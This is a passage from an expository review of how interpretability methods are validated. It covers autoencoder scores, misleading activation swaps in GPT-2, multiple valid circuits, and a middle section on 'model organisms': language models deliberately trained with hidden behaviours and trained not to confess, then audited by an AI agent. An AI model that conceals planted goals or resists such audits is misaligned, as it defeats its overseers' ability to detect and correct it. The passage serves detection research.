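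For an untrained autoencoder, this score fell almost to zero. Three existing measures distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders less well. One hardly changed, one changed on only one of the two datasets, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

With the TopK design on bird pictures, latents matched the photograph labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries apparently contained more latents that happened to occur with an attribute but didn't respond to it, a problem that couldn't be seen from matching on photographs alone.

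Nobody planted anything in these models either, so the features arose naturally. But the test is further from the middle-layer problem in other ways, because the autoencoders read image embeddings, the vectors that summarise a whole picture, and a striped belly is visible in the pixels. Klotz and colleagues could make their pairs because an image generator can add stripes to a bird. It's much less clear how to edit a text so that only the speaker's honesty changes.

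### Planting a secret in a language model

For properties like deception, researchers can train a language model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether investigators discover the behaviour. The label comes from this training rather than from the model's own neutral answers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which doesn't require looking at its activations. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The agent found it more easily in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and better training against confession made it harder to find.

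A high success rate may therefore reflect an easy planting method as much as a good investigator. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 planted models built from seven ordinary ones. Twenty were trained on false facts, six to give harmful advice, six to hide a word and one to express a preference for cats. This narrow training left traces that were easy to read in the activations. A goal that developed gradually in ordinary training might leave no comparable trace.

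*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from models with planted secrets depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. The paper proposes checking how natural such a model's activations are before using it as a test. This could remove the most artificial cases, but a model with natural-looking activations may still represent its planted secret differently from a goal it had developed itself.

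Planted behaviours also provide a less specific answer than compiled programs do. Researchers know they trained the model to hide a word, but not which direction in which layer represents it. An investigator who correctly names the word therefore hasn't confirmed the description of any particular latent used to find it.

### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Even with a known answer, the test for it can accept a wrong one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers swap a single direction instead of all the activations at a location. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply outputs its input:

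h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the value. Nothing downstream uses h₁, and h₂ is always 0, though a nonzero value would affect the output.

In this example, x = 1 in the first run and x = 5 in the second, and the researcher swaps only along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The first run has h = (1, 0, 1). The runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, but the swap spreads the difference over both units, giving h = (3, 2, 1). This turns on a pathway that the network never uses, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had swapped h₃.

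Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction to carry which name comes first, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average.

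| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

When the researchers removed the part of the direction that couldn't influence the output by itself, most of the effect disappeared in the MLP layer, but nearly all of it remained in the residual stream. So swaps along a direction can work properly, and removing that part helps to identify the cases where they don't. The illusion can occur along many directions in GPT-2's MLP layers, because at least three quarters of the dimensions there have no direct effect on the layer's output.

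Other researchers have disputed this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is somewhat artificial in the three-unit network, since a different choice of axes would make the illusory direction the genuine one. They think this objection is much weaker for GPT-2, where changing the axes would have to mix separate parts of the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping everything at the same location. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. In one model judging film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did, so the remaining directions must have moved it the opposite way by about twice the effect of the full replacement. Most of the excess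 disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest possible one. By this standard, the 140.7% in the residual stream is no better evidence than 123.6% would have been.

### More than one algorithm fits

A network may also satisfy the tests for several algorithms at once. For example, one can compute exclusive or as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

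In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute this function. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that each reproduced the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 different interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

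The problem was worse in larger networks: the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which gives some hope for models that must do many things with the same weights. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

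A method tested on the planted networks in *InterpBench* would also lose marks for finding a valid circuit other than the planted one, even if that circuit passed the same tests. The strict training should make this less common, because it stops unassigned parts from influencing the output, but it doesn't rule out other valid descriptions.

Before a swap, researchers have to specify how activations map to the algorithm's variables, and they normally assume that each variable has its own directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task can be matched to practically any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the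 input and produce activations that lead to the required output, so researchers attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. With complicated maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task, even though they couldn't perform it. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and the map might not work on new inputs. But the researchers measured accuracy on examples held out from training, so testing on ordinary held-out examples doesn't rule out the problem.

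In a small network that compared pairs of objects, maps that assumed variables were encoded as directions worked much less well in the third layer than in the first. The decline disappeared with more flexible maps. A researcher who used only directions might therefore conclude that the third layer no longer held the variables, but flexible maps would find them everywhere, including in random networks.

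### Which design comes closest

The practical reply to these objections is that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable. If a network adds three numbers, someone who only wants to predict the total hardly needs to know whether it starts with a + b or b + c. The choice of explanation matters more when researchers want to know whether a model is lying, because they can test only a small share of possible prompts, and two explanations that make the same predictions for those prompts could make different ones for the next.

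Researchers can also make the tests stricter by restricting the maps to directions, comparing each learned direction with a swap of the whole location, and repeating the analysis on a random network. In the experiments with Mary and John, maps restricted to directions came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. This restriction helps only if networks represent the relevant variables as directions.

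Board-game models come closest to providing a known answer for a learned abstraction. The model forms the representation itself, anyone can compute the right answer for every position, and a random network clearly fails. Karvonen and colleagues' study did not include a swap, in which researchers would insert the latents for one square from another game and check whether the model now predicts legal moves for the altered board. The expected result would follow from the rules of chess, just as 13 followed from arithmetic.

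Chess is still very different from ordinary language, and chess models perform only one task. *The Truth Was Never Gone* applies the same idea to a general language model using an inferred bit, though a single bit is a much simpler variable than a chess position.
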